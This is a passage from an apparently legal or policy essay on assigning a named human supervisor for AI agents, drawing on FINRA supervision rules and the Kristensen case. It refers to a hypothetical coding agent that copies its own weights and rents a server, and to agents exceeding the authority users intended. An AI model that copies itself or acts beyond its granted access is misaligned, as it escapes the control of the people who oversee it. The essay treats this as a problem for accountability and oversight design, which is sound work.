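The rule also requires more oversight than the model suggests. A firm's procedures must provide for a registered principal to review all its securities transactions and document the review in writing. Unlike approval, the review required by that paragraph can come after the transaction, but H's company would still need someone to look at a record of every copy. A supervisor could do that in bulk at the end of the day for ordinary subagents without delaying the work, but that may be too late for copied weights. The National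 Law Review article suggests requiring documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor, so its named supervisor would supplement prior approval in those cases.

### Blaming someone far from the act

Critics can object that this arrangement punishes a person for something nobody could have foreseen. The supervisor may be four handovers away from an agent that acted on an instruction that had been paraphrased twice. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* gives the objection some support, warning that AI agents may exceed the authority a user intended and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. *Kristensen* also gives it some support, since the judges wouldn't require Click Media to investigate without a warning sign.

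The best reply is that a supervisor is responsible for the arrangements, not for every unexpected act. FINRA requires a system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, which a firm can have even if an employee breaks the law. M's company couldn't have predicted that B would copy itself that day, but it could have asked why a coding agent had access to the weights and whether anyone could shut down a server that an agent rented. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms deploying agents consider similar points, including how to track an agent's actions and where to put a human in the loop. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a company would also struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen agents exceeding their permission.

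This reply works only if the named person has real control. A junior engineer who can't pause the agents, change their access or refuse the appointment doesn't deserve the blame, which should fall on the executive who made the appointment.
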